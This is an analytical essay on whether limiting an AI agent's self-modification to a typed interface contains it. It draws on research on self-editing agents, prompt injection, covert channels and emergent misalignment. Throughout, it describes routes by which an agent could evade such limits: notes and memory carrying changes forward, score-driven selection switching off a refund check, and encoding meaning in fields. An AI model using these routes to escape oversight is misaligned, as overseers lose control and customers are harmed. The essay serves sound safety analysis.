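# Does limiting the channel through which an AI agent modifies itself contain it?

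## Self-modifying agents and what containment would mean

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act in repeated steps. It reads a task, calls a tool such as a web browser or a database, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or gives up. Many agents now also change how they will act next time by saving notes, rewriting their own instructions and storing procedures that worked. A few research systems edit their own program or the model inside it. Self-modification means any lasting change in an agent's behavior caused by its own actions.

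Self-modification is useful because an agent that learns a shop's refund policy on Monday should not have to learn it again on Tuesday. It also means that the agent people are running is not quite the one they tested. One proposed safeguard is to give the agent a single narrow way to change itself, through a form with fixed fields that each accept only a few values. Programmers call such a form a typed interface because each field specifies what it accepts, such as a number in a range or an item from a list, and rejects anything else. The interface that designers provide for self-change is the agent's declared channel. All the other paths by which its actions can alter its later behaviour are its other routes. Whether a narrow declared channel contains an agent depends on what changes the channel still allows and how much the agent can change by other routes.

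### The parts of an agent

Engineers usually split an agent into the model and everything around it, which they call the harness. According to Wei, Guan and colleagues in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), the harness runs the loop of model calls and tool calls, builds the text that the model reads, keeps memory between sessions and enforces permissions, among other things. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) defines a self-evolving agent by which of its internal states it can modify, regardless of its components. Systems now exist that let an agent change almost any part of the model or the harness.

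In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter model study its right and wrong answers to mathematics problems and write programs that edit its weights directly, with no training step. The weights are the learned numbers from which the model computes every output. Each round produced eight candidate edits. The harness scored them on 500 problems whose text the editing sessions could not read, and merged the best one into the model if it beat the current version. The edited model then wrote the next round of edits. Over five rounds, accuracy on a separate test set rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. In each edit, the change to any one weight matrix could have a rank of at most 64, which limits how many independent directions it alters, and a size of at most a tenth of the matrix's own.

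The prompt is the text that the model reads before it starts a task. OpenClaw, an agent program that people can run on their own machines, comes with a character file for the agent. The *SOUL.md template* for this file contains the line "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to let the user know about any changes. Memory holds what the agent keeps from earlier sessions. In an experiment in *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026), an agent met users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it decided whether to store those exchanges. Skills are written procedures for recurring tasks. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* creates them from experience, improves them during use, and loads them automatically when a similar task comes up.

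Tools are the functions an agent can call, and some agents make their own. Wei and colleagues describe a simulated office job in which the coding agent Codex wrote tools for looking up and summarising spreadsheet data, and kept them for later tasks. Its tool calls on the first task fell from 13 to 3, though the task took about 50% longer. Some agents can also edit their control code, the program that decides when to call the model and what to do with the answer. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the part that solves tasks and the part that rewrites the agent into one editable Python program, so the agent can also change how it revises itself. The underlying model stayed frozen, and in the main experiments the agent also couldn't change the scoring or the rule for choosing which versions to build on.

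The same words can have different effects depending on which part of an agent's system or input contains them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) gives the example of a sentence telling an agent to choose the fastest option for a user even if it costs more. On a web page, the sentence is somebody's claim. In long-term memory it becomes the user's preference, in a workflow rule it affects many later tasks, and in a tool-call template it can cause the agent to spend money. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do, but the program, not the model, enforces the rules on what it may do. An agent that rewrites its prompt there does not change its permissions.

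### Self-modification as a state update

Let $s_t$ stand for everything at step $t$ that shapes how the agent will act: weights, prompt, memory, skills, tools and control code. Then

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, d_t, w_t)$$

where $d_t$ is the edit that the agent makes through its declared channel (possibly no edit at all), $w_t$ is whatever else its actions have altered, and $F$ is the machinery that turns all this into the next version of the agent. Tallam uses a similar equation, in which the next state depends on the present state, the task, feedback from the environment and the action taken. Chen and colleagues divide the agent into weights, memory, tools and workflow, and count files, messages and web pages as environment. On their accounting a remark that the agent leaves in a shared document is no part of the agent. The agent may still read it tomorrow and act on it, so here it goes into $w_t$.

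Narrowing the channel reduces a large set of possible edits $d_t$ to a small one, but does not change $w_t$ or $F$.

Researchers already narrow $d_t$ for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) restricts self-edits, which could in principle be any program, to training data and training settings, because arbitrary edits are hard to construct and evaluate. *PACE* (2026), in which a frozen model with 9 billion parameters revises its own harness, restricts one kind of edit further. The model may set only a role, requirements, a response format and a temperature (which controls how random its word choice is), and the program checks these against a schema without running any code. PACE also accepts free-form changes to its problem-solving code, which it checks for syntax and tests on 12 validation examples.

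An invented example, the refund agent, keeps only the first kind of edit. It answers customers of an online shop and can pay refunds. It may change itself only by filling in a record with five fields:

| Field | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Tone of replies | 4 |
| Number of retries when a step fails | 8 |
| Order in which it tries its five tools | 120 |
| Confidence it needs before it acts | 16 |
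| Ten on/off switches | 1,024 |

One of the ten switches controls whether a refund needs a second check before the money goes out. Multiplying the number of possibilities in each row gives 62,914,560 possible records, and each filled-in record is a $d_t$. The agent also has a notes file it can read and write, a web browser, and a ticket system through which customers and staff reach it. The notes, the tickets and anything the agent changes on the web are part of $w_t$.

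### Containment as a bound on behaviour

Containment, for an agent like this, is a bound on how far its later behaviour can move. Write $\pi_s$ for the agent's policy in state $s$, meaning the probability it gives to each action in each situation. Containment to within $B$ holds if

$$\mathrm{dist}(\pi_{s_t}, \pi_{s_0}) \le B$$

for every state $s_t$ that the agent can reach from its starting state $s_0$, by any mixture of permitted edits and other effects. The word "any" is demanding: a bound that holds only while the notes file stays empty is a bound on some other agent.

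Much also depends on how distance is measured. A new tone moves the agent further than flipping the second-check switch if distance counts changed words in replies, but less far if it counts money paid out without review. A useful measure therefore has to give weight to the behaviour that could do harm. Tallam includes such weights in a measure of drift, which multiplies how far each layer of the agent has moved by that layer's relevance to safety, then adds up the results. But this measures changes in the agent's state, and a small change in state can produce a large change in behaviour, as one switch out of ten does here. Limiting the size of edits therefore does not by itself limit what the agent does.

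Preventing leaks is a different goal from containing self-modification. Butler Lampson's confinement problem of 1973 concerned programs that might leak their users' data to somebody else. The refund agent could turn off the second check without leaking anything, or leak a customer's address before it had changed at all. The two problems share methods because an agent that leaves a message for its later self is sending information along a path, possibly one that nobody intended for that use.

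### Three sources of danger

How much a narrow channel helps depends on what is pushing the agent to change, and there are at least three candidates.

One is blind selection by a score. Suppose the shop tries out many records and keeps whichever earns the best customer ratings. Customers like fast refunds and the second check slows them down, so the winning record will probably have the check switched off, even though nobody, including the agent, intended this. Chen and colleagues point out that an estimate of how useful an update is doesn't provide evidence that anyone has authorised it, though such a loop tends to conflate the two. Zhang and Li's weight-editing loop shows how small a gain can be enough for an edit to be accepted. In the third round, the harness merged an edit that gained 0.10 percentage points, which on 500 problems with four answers each is two more correct answers out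 of 2,000. The acceptance rule measured only performance in mathematics, not anything else the edit might have changed.

An outsider can also do the pushing, by feeding the agent bad input. In prompt injection, text that the agent reads as data acts on it as an instruction. For example, a customer of the shop might write in a ticket that management has suspended second checks until Friday. The GitHub Advisory Database's security notice *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) describes a similar weakness in OpenClaw. OpenClaw's agent could change the program's configuration through a tool, except for settings on a list that the developers maintained by hand. New settings appeared faster than the developers extended the list. A model influenced by injected text could therefore save unsafe values that survived a restart, including ones that affected command execution and credential forwarding.

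An agent may plan to change itself for ordinary reasons. A model that reasons about how to close tickets can notice that a second check stands in the way and look for the easiest way to remove it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses the worst version of this case, in which an adversary controls the agent's planner, code, skills, memory policy and choice of model. Its protocol checks effects at a point the agent cannot edit, rather than trying to control the agent's internals. For example, a payment goes through only if a separate ledger shows that this version of the agent still has the authority to make it. Capability security, an older tradition in computing, likewise limits what a program can reach.

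These cases need separate answers because each kind of pressure acts on different parts of the system. Selection by score can find only what the loop varies and keeps. If the shop varies the record and wipes everything else between trials, narrowing the record narrows the whole search, but it does not if the notes carry over from one trial to the next. An outsider works through whatever the agent reads, usually without seeing the record or knowing what the switches do. A planning agent can see the form, the notes and the tools together, and can spread a change over many small steps, none of which looks like self-modification.

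### The case for narrowing and the case against

Supporters of narrowing the channel can argue that it makes edits few, readable and checkable for the people in charge. Sixty-three million records are too many to read, but each fits on a line, and a program can refuse every record in which the second check is off. The prototype in *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) shows a proposed change of settings on a card with the old and new values, where available, and a button to accept it. The user can revert the change later if nothing else has changed in the meantime. *PatchBoard* (2026) tries each edit on a temporary copy and rejects malformed ones before they reach the shared state. *PRECEPT* (2026), which revises a library of security principles for coding agents, allows only a closed set of operations, each of which changes one named target, so every version of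 the library is its starting version plus a recorded series of edits. After the security flaw, OpenClaw's developers replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones, so by default the agent can no longer change a setting that nobody has thought about.

Critics of the idea reply that an agent can still change by other routes. The agent's configuration tool in OpenClaw no longer writes settings, but OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* warns that scheduled jobs keep running after the conversation that created them, and that a changed skill file takes effect on the agent's next turn. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) bars agents from editing loaded skills on their own authority, and has to count any indirect side effect on the stored file as an attempted edit. Memory alone can preserve a change. Tallam gave an agent a brisker self-description, let it accumulate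 memories and then restored the original text. The agent's score for the brisk, decisive style fell only from 7.0 to 5.4, compared with 2.0 for an agent that had never changed, so about two-thirds of the shift survived. The test was small, with five tasks and another model as the judge, but it fits evidence cited by Chen and colleagues that agents can become less safe through experience of harmless tasks, a pattern some researchers call misevolution. Tallam also expects optimisation pressure, the tendency of training or planning to favour whatever raises the score, to move to less watched layers when they offer an easier path to the same behaviour. Making edits readable also protects people only if somebody reads them, and under the setting called Full Access, OpenClaw by default applies an agent's permitted changes without human approval.

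## What a typed interface limits and what it lets through

Each edit picks one of the refund agent's 62,914,560 possible records, which takes about 25.9 bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and four letters of plain text take up more than 25.9 of them. But the agent may make many edits, and how much they can change it in total depends on what the program does with the old record when a new one arrives.

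### Overwriting and appending

Let $c_t$ be the part of the agent's state that the record controls. If each new record replaces the last one, then

$$c_{t+1} = d_t$$

and after one edit or ten thousand the agent still has one of the same 62,914,560 settings. Its owners can list them all before they switch it on. Now suppose the program keeps the old records and the agent reads the whole pile each morning. Then

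$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, d_t)$$

and every edit multiplies the number of possible states by 62,914,560. At one edit a day, a year brings the number to $62{,}914{,}560^{365}$, which has 2,847 digits. In bits that is about 9,450, as much as 1,200 characters of plain text, or half a page of instructions.

Whether an agent overwrites or appends therefore matters more than the size of each edit. An agent that appends one bit a day will store more than 1,000 bits in less than three years, while one that overwrites a 1,000-bit record never will.

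Edits can also accumulate without a record. Zhang and Li's weight-editing loop capped each edit at rank 64 and a tenth of the current matrix's size, but it did not cap the total. Five merged edits can therefore reach a combined rank of 320 and change the matrix by up to 61% of its original size, because $1.1^5 \approx 1.61$. To make a cap hold over a whole run, a designer has to compare each new version with the original model, not with the previous version.

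Overwriting limits the agent only if the agent can't read a copy of the old records. Engineers have good reason to keep old versions so they can review and undo changes, and this does no harm if the agent can't read the log. But if the agent copies each record into its notes file before replacing it, the notes become the appended list.

### What the type check buys

The check takes little computation and does not rely on the model's judgment. If a customer's ticket leads the model to try to set its tone to "friendly, and approve every refund", the program finds that this phrase is not one of the four permitted tones and keeps the old record.

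Fixed fields also make testing manageable. The record consists of 14 separate choices (four fields with several values and ten switches), with 168 values between them. Testers can try each value alone, then all 6,724 pairs of values from different choices. Testing pairs matters because a low confidence threshold may be harmless while the second check is on but harmful once it is off. These tests could still miss a problem that requires three particular settings. Testing all 62,914,560 records is also possible, since 1,000 machines would need about 44 days at a minute per record, whereas no such plan exists for an agent that can rewrite its own code.

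Undoing an edit is also easy, because the old settings fit on one line and the program can restore them exactly. Undoing it does not recover refunds the agent has already paid or remove anything the agent wrote elsewhere in the meantime.

A valid record can still be unsafe. The type check only compares a record with the form, while the harm depends on what the agent then does with customers and money. A record that turns off the second check, for example, passes the type check. The designers can delete that switch if they know that it is dangerous. That leaves 31,457,280 settings, or 24.9 bits, so by the count the interface has hardly changed, although it may have lost its most harmful option. A record can also become less safe without changing. For example, a tool order that passed every test may become risky when the shop gives one of the tools access to a new account.

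### Free text as a program

Suppose the record also had a sixth field, a note of up to 200 characters. With 95 printable characters, a full note carries about 1,314 bits, fifty times as much as the rest of the record. Even that figure understates the change, because a language model interprets the note. Programmers wrote the effects of the original fields in advance, so four settings for tone can produce only four tones. The note can set conditions and describe actions that no field mentions, such as approving any refund for a customer who writes "urgent". It can also direct the model to a file of any length, and "Follow the instructions in notes.txt" takes only 36 characters. Limits that the harness enforces in code still hold. If the payment program rejects payments above $100, the note cannot override that limit.

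The note is in effect a program, and the model is the machine that runs it. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is computer security's general account of this problem. LangSec's *The Tower of Babel* blames the insecurity of the Internet on ad hoc input handling. It recommends that designers treat valid inputs as a formal language, meaning a precisely defined set of permitted strings. A program called a recogniser then rejects any string outside that set before the rest of the system processes it.

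In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) rank input languages by how powerful a recogniser each one needs. A machine with a small fixed memory can check the simplest languages. The most expressive need a general-purpose computer, and their recognisers may never finish on a bad input or may let an attacker perform arbitrary computation. They advise using a recogniser just strong enough for the language, and avoiding the design of input languages that need strong ones. The original refund record is a finite list, which is about as simple as an input language can be.

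Simplicity also helps with another kind of mistake. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues trace input-handling bugs to checks too weak for what the program assumes and to components that interpret the same input differently. For example, if a record contains the second-check switch twice, the checker might read the first copy and the agent the second. For a simple language, engineers can prove that two recognisers accept exactly the same strings. Sassaman and colleagues point out that no general method can do this for grammars more powerful than deterministic context-free ones, a class that includes the query languages of several common databases.

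Checking that the free-text note is valid is trivial, since any string of up to 200 characters passes, but judging its effects is difficult. *Stopping 0 Days with Formal Languages*, a set of slides on LangSec, compares a sufficiently complex input processor to a virtual machine that runs its inputs as code. The slides cite Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given property (unless all programs have it or none do). The theorem does not strictly apply to a model that answers in a fixed number of steps, because such a model is not a general-purpose computer. An agent that can loop and write files comes much closer to being one. Either way, nobody can tell from reading a note what a model will do with it on unseen tickets.

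Security researchers call the unplanned computer inside such a system a weird machine. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the set of behaviours that a compiled program can produce but that the language it was written in cannot express. For the refund agent, the form is that language, and the weird machine is everything a filled-in form can make the agent do beyond what its fields describe.

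*Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) extends the idea to chains of AI components where each stage trusts its input as much as its own context. An attacker's text therefore gains authority at every handover, an effect the paper calls trust laundering. The free-text note would be one of these handovers. A customer writes a claim in a ticket, the agent summarises it in the note, and by the next day the claim is part of the agent's own configuration.

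If the model reads its own record, it can give unplanned meanings even to fields without free text. For example, it could use one of the 120 tool orders as a code word for something it worked out earlier. The limit of 25.9 bits still holds, but the designers no longer know what each setting means. They can avoid this by having the program apply the record without putting its contents in the prompt.

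### A theorem about bounded capacity

In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent that rewrites itself can still learn reliably from data. Their answer depends on the set of everything the agent could become, which the count of records also measures.

In learning theory, a learner chooses a rule from a set of possible rules, called its hypothesis class. The capacity of the class, which is unrelated to channel capacity, is called its VC dimension. It is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. A class with a high VC dimension can fit almost any data, so a good fit is weak evidence for the chosen rule. A class is learnable, in the strong sense that Wang and colleagues use, if some fixed number of examples gives the learner a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of getting within a chosen error $\varepsilon$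 of the best rule in the class, whatever distribution the data come from.

A self-modifying agent moves from one class to another. Let $\mathcal{H}_{\text{reach}}(u)$ contain every class it can reach if it makes an edit only when it can prove that the edit immediately raises its utility $u$. The theorem is that self-modification preserves learnability if and only if

$$\sup_{H' \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{reach}}(u)} \mathrm{VC}(H') < \infty$$

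or in words, if a single finite number caps the VC dimension of every class within reach.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the training and validation samples are independent of each other, and losses lie between 0 and 1. The agent edits one aspect of itself at a time while the others stay the same. The theorem covers the number of examples but not computing time.

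The proof first supposes that a cap $K$ exists. With $m$ examples, the gap between measured and true error is then at most on the order of $\sqrt{(K + \log(1/\delta))/m}$ for all the rules at once, so a rule that does well on the sample will do nearly as well in general, whatever edits the agent has made. If no cap exists, the agent can reach classes of VC dimension $k$ for every $k$. Learning such a class takes on the order of $k/\varepsilon$ examples, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every class the agent can reach.

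For the half with the cap, Wang and colleagues assume more than the formula suggests, namely that every class the agent adopts lies inside one reference family whose own VC dimension is at most $K$. Capping each class separately would not work. A class that contains a single rule has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can switch freely among such classes can still pick whichever rule fits its data perfectly, which is memorising and not learning. The cap therefore has to cover all the classes within reach taken together.

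The refund agent passes this test if it overwrites its record. If the rest of the agent is frozen, we can treat each record as one fixed rule for approving or refusing refunds. A set of $N$ rules has a VC dimension of at most $\log_2 N$, so the VC dimension here is at most 25. By Hoeffding's inequality, the shop could use 4,330 randomly drawn tickets with known right answers to estimate the error rates of all 62,914,560 records to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence that every estimate is that close. If the agent appends its edits instead, the same guarantee would take about 1.3 million tickets after a year, and the number keeps rising for as long as the agent runs.

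Wang and colleagues use the theorem to derive a rule that accepts an edit only if it passes two gates. The new version must belong to the capped family, and its measured error on the validation data must be lower than the old version's by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$, where $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest likely gap between measured and true error. The margin includes $\varepsilon_V$ twice because the measurements may understate the new version's error and overstate the old version's. The true error therefore falls by at least $\tau$ with each edit, which limits the number of edits. If the error starts at 30%, cannot go below 10% and must fall by at least one percentage point with each edit, the agent can make at most 20 edits. In one of their experiments, an agent that could expand without limit ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 under the two gates.

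These guarantees cover only the agent's error on whatever task the designers chose to score, so they don't determine what it learns to do. If the shop scores its agent on customer ratings, the agent can learn that skipping the second check raises its score, and every statistical guarantee will still hold. Average error can also be low despite rare disasters, and the guarantees may not cover an attacker's tickets, which are not random draws from last month's.

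In a follow-up, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a self-modifying agent must both behave acceptably now and remain teachable, meaning that it can still take in corrections from people after any series of permitted edits. A cap on capacity does not guarantee this, because an agent can also become unteachable by shrinking. It might lose the concepts it needs to understand a correction, or give human feedback less and less weight while it continues to learn from task rewards. If one of the refund agent's ten switches controlled whether it reads corrections from staff, a single valid edit would make it unteachable.

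### Systems that restrict edits

Most engineers who restrict self-edits are trying to build better agents, and on the evidence so far the restrictions are often associated with better results. The clearest case is HarnessCompass, in which one model revises the harness of a coding agent that starts with a single shell tool and a short prompt. *HARNESS COMPASS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets rules for what an edit may contain and where it may go. An edit may not name a particular task, test or private function, and code may not branch on words that occur only in certain tasks. New abilities, such as running tests automatically, must go into tools or other executable parts, while advice must go into the prompt or memory.

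The system practised on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, and was then tested on the other 450. With these rules as its only special feature, it raised the share of unseen tasks solved from 51.6% to 58.4%. AHE, an earlier method with freer editing, reached 54.7% after 20 rounds. The full HarnessCompass reached 60.4% in five rounds, using feedback from the coding agent and a procedure that develops code and advice separately before merging them. When Zhang and colleagues added the feedback without the merging procedure, the score on the practice tasks rose from 62% to 66%, but the score on unseen tasks fell from 58.4% to 55.8%. This fits their view that freer or richer search tends to result in memorising the practice tasks, and that the rules limit this.

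HarnessCompass is much weaker as containment. Its rules are instructions in the editing model's prompt, so they hold only as long as the model follows them. The same model also has to check its own edits and revert any made in the wrong place.

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) enforces part of the restriction in code. Its security-testing agent revises itself after failed attempts at a target. It can edit four layers: its general strategy, its rules for working in the environment, its handling of tool output and its library of skills. A program skips any edit that would reach outside the agent's own directory or touch the entry points for scoring. It also reverts changes to a layer that fail a syntax check or stop the agent from starting. Averaged over four models and four sets of tasks, the agent solved 13.6 percentage points more of the targets than its unchanged starting version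 did in 16 attempts.

Fan and colleagues also compared CyberEvolver with HGM, a method that rewrites an agent's code without dividing it into layers. On 40 web vulnerabilities that the agents had to find without a description, CyberEvolver solved 37.5% with up to 16 variants per target. HGM solved 25.0% after 640 evaluations, and 72% of its variants did little more than wrap existing tools. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the restriction, because CyberEvolver also had a better way of diagnosing failures and HGM was built for ordinary coding. Within each layer, CyberEvolver can still write any text or code that parses. The results show that structure helps a search find working attacks, but they are hardly evidence that it makes the agent easier to contain.

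*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the three systems that aims at safety. It uses records of an agent's past runs to revise the agent's safety prompt and a bank of safety skills, and it also trains the underlying model. Each edit to the harness changes only one component. The system then runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, and keeps the new one only if its average reward rises by a set margin and it does not get worse on safety, ordinary usefulness or the mechanics of calling tools. Every accepted edit comes with a version history and a condition for undoing it.

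With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the score for complying with harmful requests on the AgentHarm benchmark fell from 56.45 to 12.27. The success rate of prompt injections on another benchmark, AgentDojo, fell from 2.37% to 0.79%. The agent also became less useful, as its score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks fell from 83.09 to 71.31. When Mao and colleagues left the model untrained and changed only the skills, the harmful score fell to 16.80 and the harmless one to 77.46, so adding training made the agent somewhat safer but even less useful. With a second small model, the full system raised the harmless score from 43.57 to 63.43. The main experiments vary the kind of content the system edits, how it retrieves skills and which model proposes edits. They do not compare the one-component rule with freer editing, so they cannot show how the rule itself helps or hurts.

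These measure safety better than a count of solved tasks, but they describe only the edits that the loop accepted. A bound would have to cover every edit it could accept, and the form for editing skills leaves that set very large. One field allows four operations (add, update, merge or no change) and another allows three types of skill, giving 12 combinations, or about 3.6 bits, but the skill itself is free text that the agent later reads as guidance. The bank also grew from 26 skills to 47 during the experiment. The agent sees only a few skills in any one run, but the amount it can store and later retrieve grows with each skill added.

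## How much a few bits can change

Suppose the shop wipes the refund agent's notes each night and closes every other route, so that only the five-field record carries information from one day to the next, and each new version replaces the last. The designers can then calculate how much information passes from today's agent to tomorrow's, and it is very little. But the shop's losses depend on the effect that information has, which the calculation doesn't measure.

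### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures information by surprise. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a certain event carries none and a rare one carries many. The entropy of a variable $X$ is its average surprise:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The refund record has an entropy of 25.9 bits if the agent picks every possible record equally often, and less if it picks some more often than others. If the agent turns off the second check on one day in a hundred, that switch has an entropy of 0.08 bits. The formula includes how often the agent does this, but not the consequences.

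A channel takes an input $X$ and delivers an output $Y$. Here $X$ is the record that the agent submits and $Y$ is the settings it runs under the next day. Noise can make the two differ. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about the input that remains once somebody has seen the output, and subtracting it gives the mutual information, the amount that gets through:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

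If the output always reveals the input, everything gets through. If the two are independent, nothing does. A sender can also choose how often to use each input, and some choices suit a channel better than others. Capacity is the mutual information under the best choice:

$$C = \max_{P(X)} I(X;Y)$$

This gives capacity in bits per use. Capacity in bits per unit of time is the maximum of the ratio of $I(X;Y)$ to the average time per use.

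In *Covert Channel Capacity*, Millen calculates the capacity of a machine with two states and three users, who can only flip the state. One user sends by flipping or not flipping, another reads the state, and the third adds noise. The capacity is $1 - H(V)$, where $V$ records whether everyone except the sender has flipped an odd or an even number of times. If the others never flip, the channel carries one bit. If their total is odd one time in ten, the channel carries 0.53 bits, and if it is odd half the time, the channel carries nothing. But a reader who knows what the third user did can correct for it and recover the whole bit. Similarly, staff who sometimes change the refund agent's switches by hand add noise to its channel, but the agent can correct for that noise if it is given a log of their changes.

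### A channel with zero capacity

Capacity is a long-run average, which makes it a poor guide to short messages. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give an example of a channel with two symbols and no noise that gets slower each time somebody uses it. The first use takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third 4 and the $n$th $2^{n-1}$. Each use sends one bit, so sending $n$ bits takes $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-1} = 2^n - 1$ ticks, and the capacity is

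$$C = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{n}{2^n - 1} = 0$$

Yet the channel delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks without error, and any finite message gets through eventually. If a tick is one second, 10 bits take 17 minutes. Sending a complete refund record, which needs 26 uses of the channel, takes about two years, but turning off the second check takes one second.

Their other example is a channel that delivers 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero. Capacity is the right measure for smuggling out long files over a long time, but not for a secret or an instruction that fits into the first few ticks.

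### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a second test alongside capacity, the small message criterion. Its three factors are the message's length ($n$ bits), the time it takes ($\tau$), and its fidelity ($\rho$ per cent), which matters because a garbled message may be harmless. Designers decide which combinations they will tolerate, and they can set tighter limits for more sensitive information.

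The message that matters for the refund agent is one bit long, and the harness applies it perfectly at the next edit. Slowing the channel to one edit a week delays the message by at most a week. Adding noise doesn't help much either. If the harness ignored nine edits in ten at random, an agent that submitted the same record 44 times would still have a 99% chance of getting it through, and it could tell from its own refunds when one had worked, and stop. Since even one bit is too much, the designers have to remove the switch from the form and let staff set it.

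They can be less strict about the tone field, because they wrote and approved all four of its settings. The US Defense Department's Orange Book graded covert channels by rate alone, and by that measure the tone field looks worse than the switch, because it carries two bits and the switch carries one.

Suppose the shop pays 400 refunds a day, averaging $60 each, and the second check stops one in twenty. Turning off that check costs the shop $1,200 a day. The same one-bit message would cost a shop ten times the size $12,000 a day.

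### What the receiver already contains

One bit can do this because the programmers have already written a payment routine that works with or without the second check, and the bit only selects whether the check runs. A program that had never handled a refund would have to receive thousands of lines of code to gain the same ability.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this idea into a definition. The complexity of a task $T$ at a score of $\delta$, given a model $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use the model:

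$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

($C$ here is a length in bits, not a channel capacity.) The more the model already contains, the shorter the program can be. The worrying case for a limit on self-modification is a harmful behaviour that has very low complexity given the model the agent runs on.

### Thirteen numbers

Engineers often adapt a model with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction of low rank, called an adapter. For a model with seven billion weights, even the smallest ordinary adapter contains millions of numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found a way to use far fewer. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds to each weight matrix $W$ the correction

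$$U\Sigma\,(v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u)\,V^{\top}$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ itself and describe its strongest directions, and the $P_i$ are random matrices that stay fixed. Training sets only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, and all the matrices in the model can share them. Thirteen such numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, slightly more than eight refund records.

Morris and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem and a program rewards correct answers. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. When they instead trained the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions, accuracy reached only 83%. Their explanation is that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about success, while a worked solution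 also contains many details of wording, which the model has to store because nothing in the training marks which ones matter.

The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain, because another set of their results has the untrained model starting at 88.2%. The effect is easier to see on harder tests, after training on harder problems:

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | Average of six tests |
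|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training the whole model. The comparison is rough, since the first and last rows come from another group's measurements. Llama, Meta's family of open models, needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen for the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training may have included problems similar to those in the tests. All their tests were in mathematics.

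Larger models also needed fewer numbers to get within 5% of their best performance. If this holds for other behaviour, the same cap in bits may be strict for one model but loose for its successor.

A short message can still be hard to find, and Morris and colleagues had to run reinforcement learning to find theirs. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, show that with so few numbers there is an easier way. Their program loads a candidate adapter, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of all the scores so far to pick the next candidate. It never computes a gradient, the usual guide to how each weight should change. Across ten models, this search matched or beat reinforcement learning when there were at most four numbers to set. For the models with seven or eight billion weights, it needed about 2,000 attempted solutions on average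 to pass the final accuracy of reinforcement learning, which used 101,000. (This comparison counts only the answer that a model produces when it always takes its most likely next word.)

A narrow interface allows only a small set of edits, which is easier for the owners to test but also easier for a scoring loop to search. If some record improves customer ratings by making the agent skip the second check, the loop will find it sooner when there are fewer records to try.

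### Narrow training, broad effects

Thirteen numbers made a model better at the task its trainers had chosen, but other small changes have had effects well beyond the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues then produced the same effect with an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, which changes a weight matrix in only one direction.

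Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained a single rank-1 adapter on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, then asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. The share of answers that another model judged coherent but harmful rose sharply, although the trained model responded to openly harmful requests much as before.

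About 40 examples of safe advice then made the model's answers safe again. A second round of risky advice seemed to have no effect, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again. They also tracked the direction in which the adapter was moving, because Turner and colleagues had linked a sudden turn to the onset of misalignment. They saw a turn in the first phase of training but none in the later phases, including the one that restored safe answers, so someone watching the weights only for such a turn would have missed that change.

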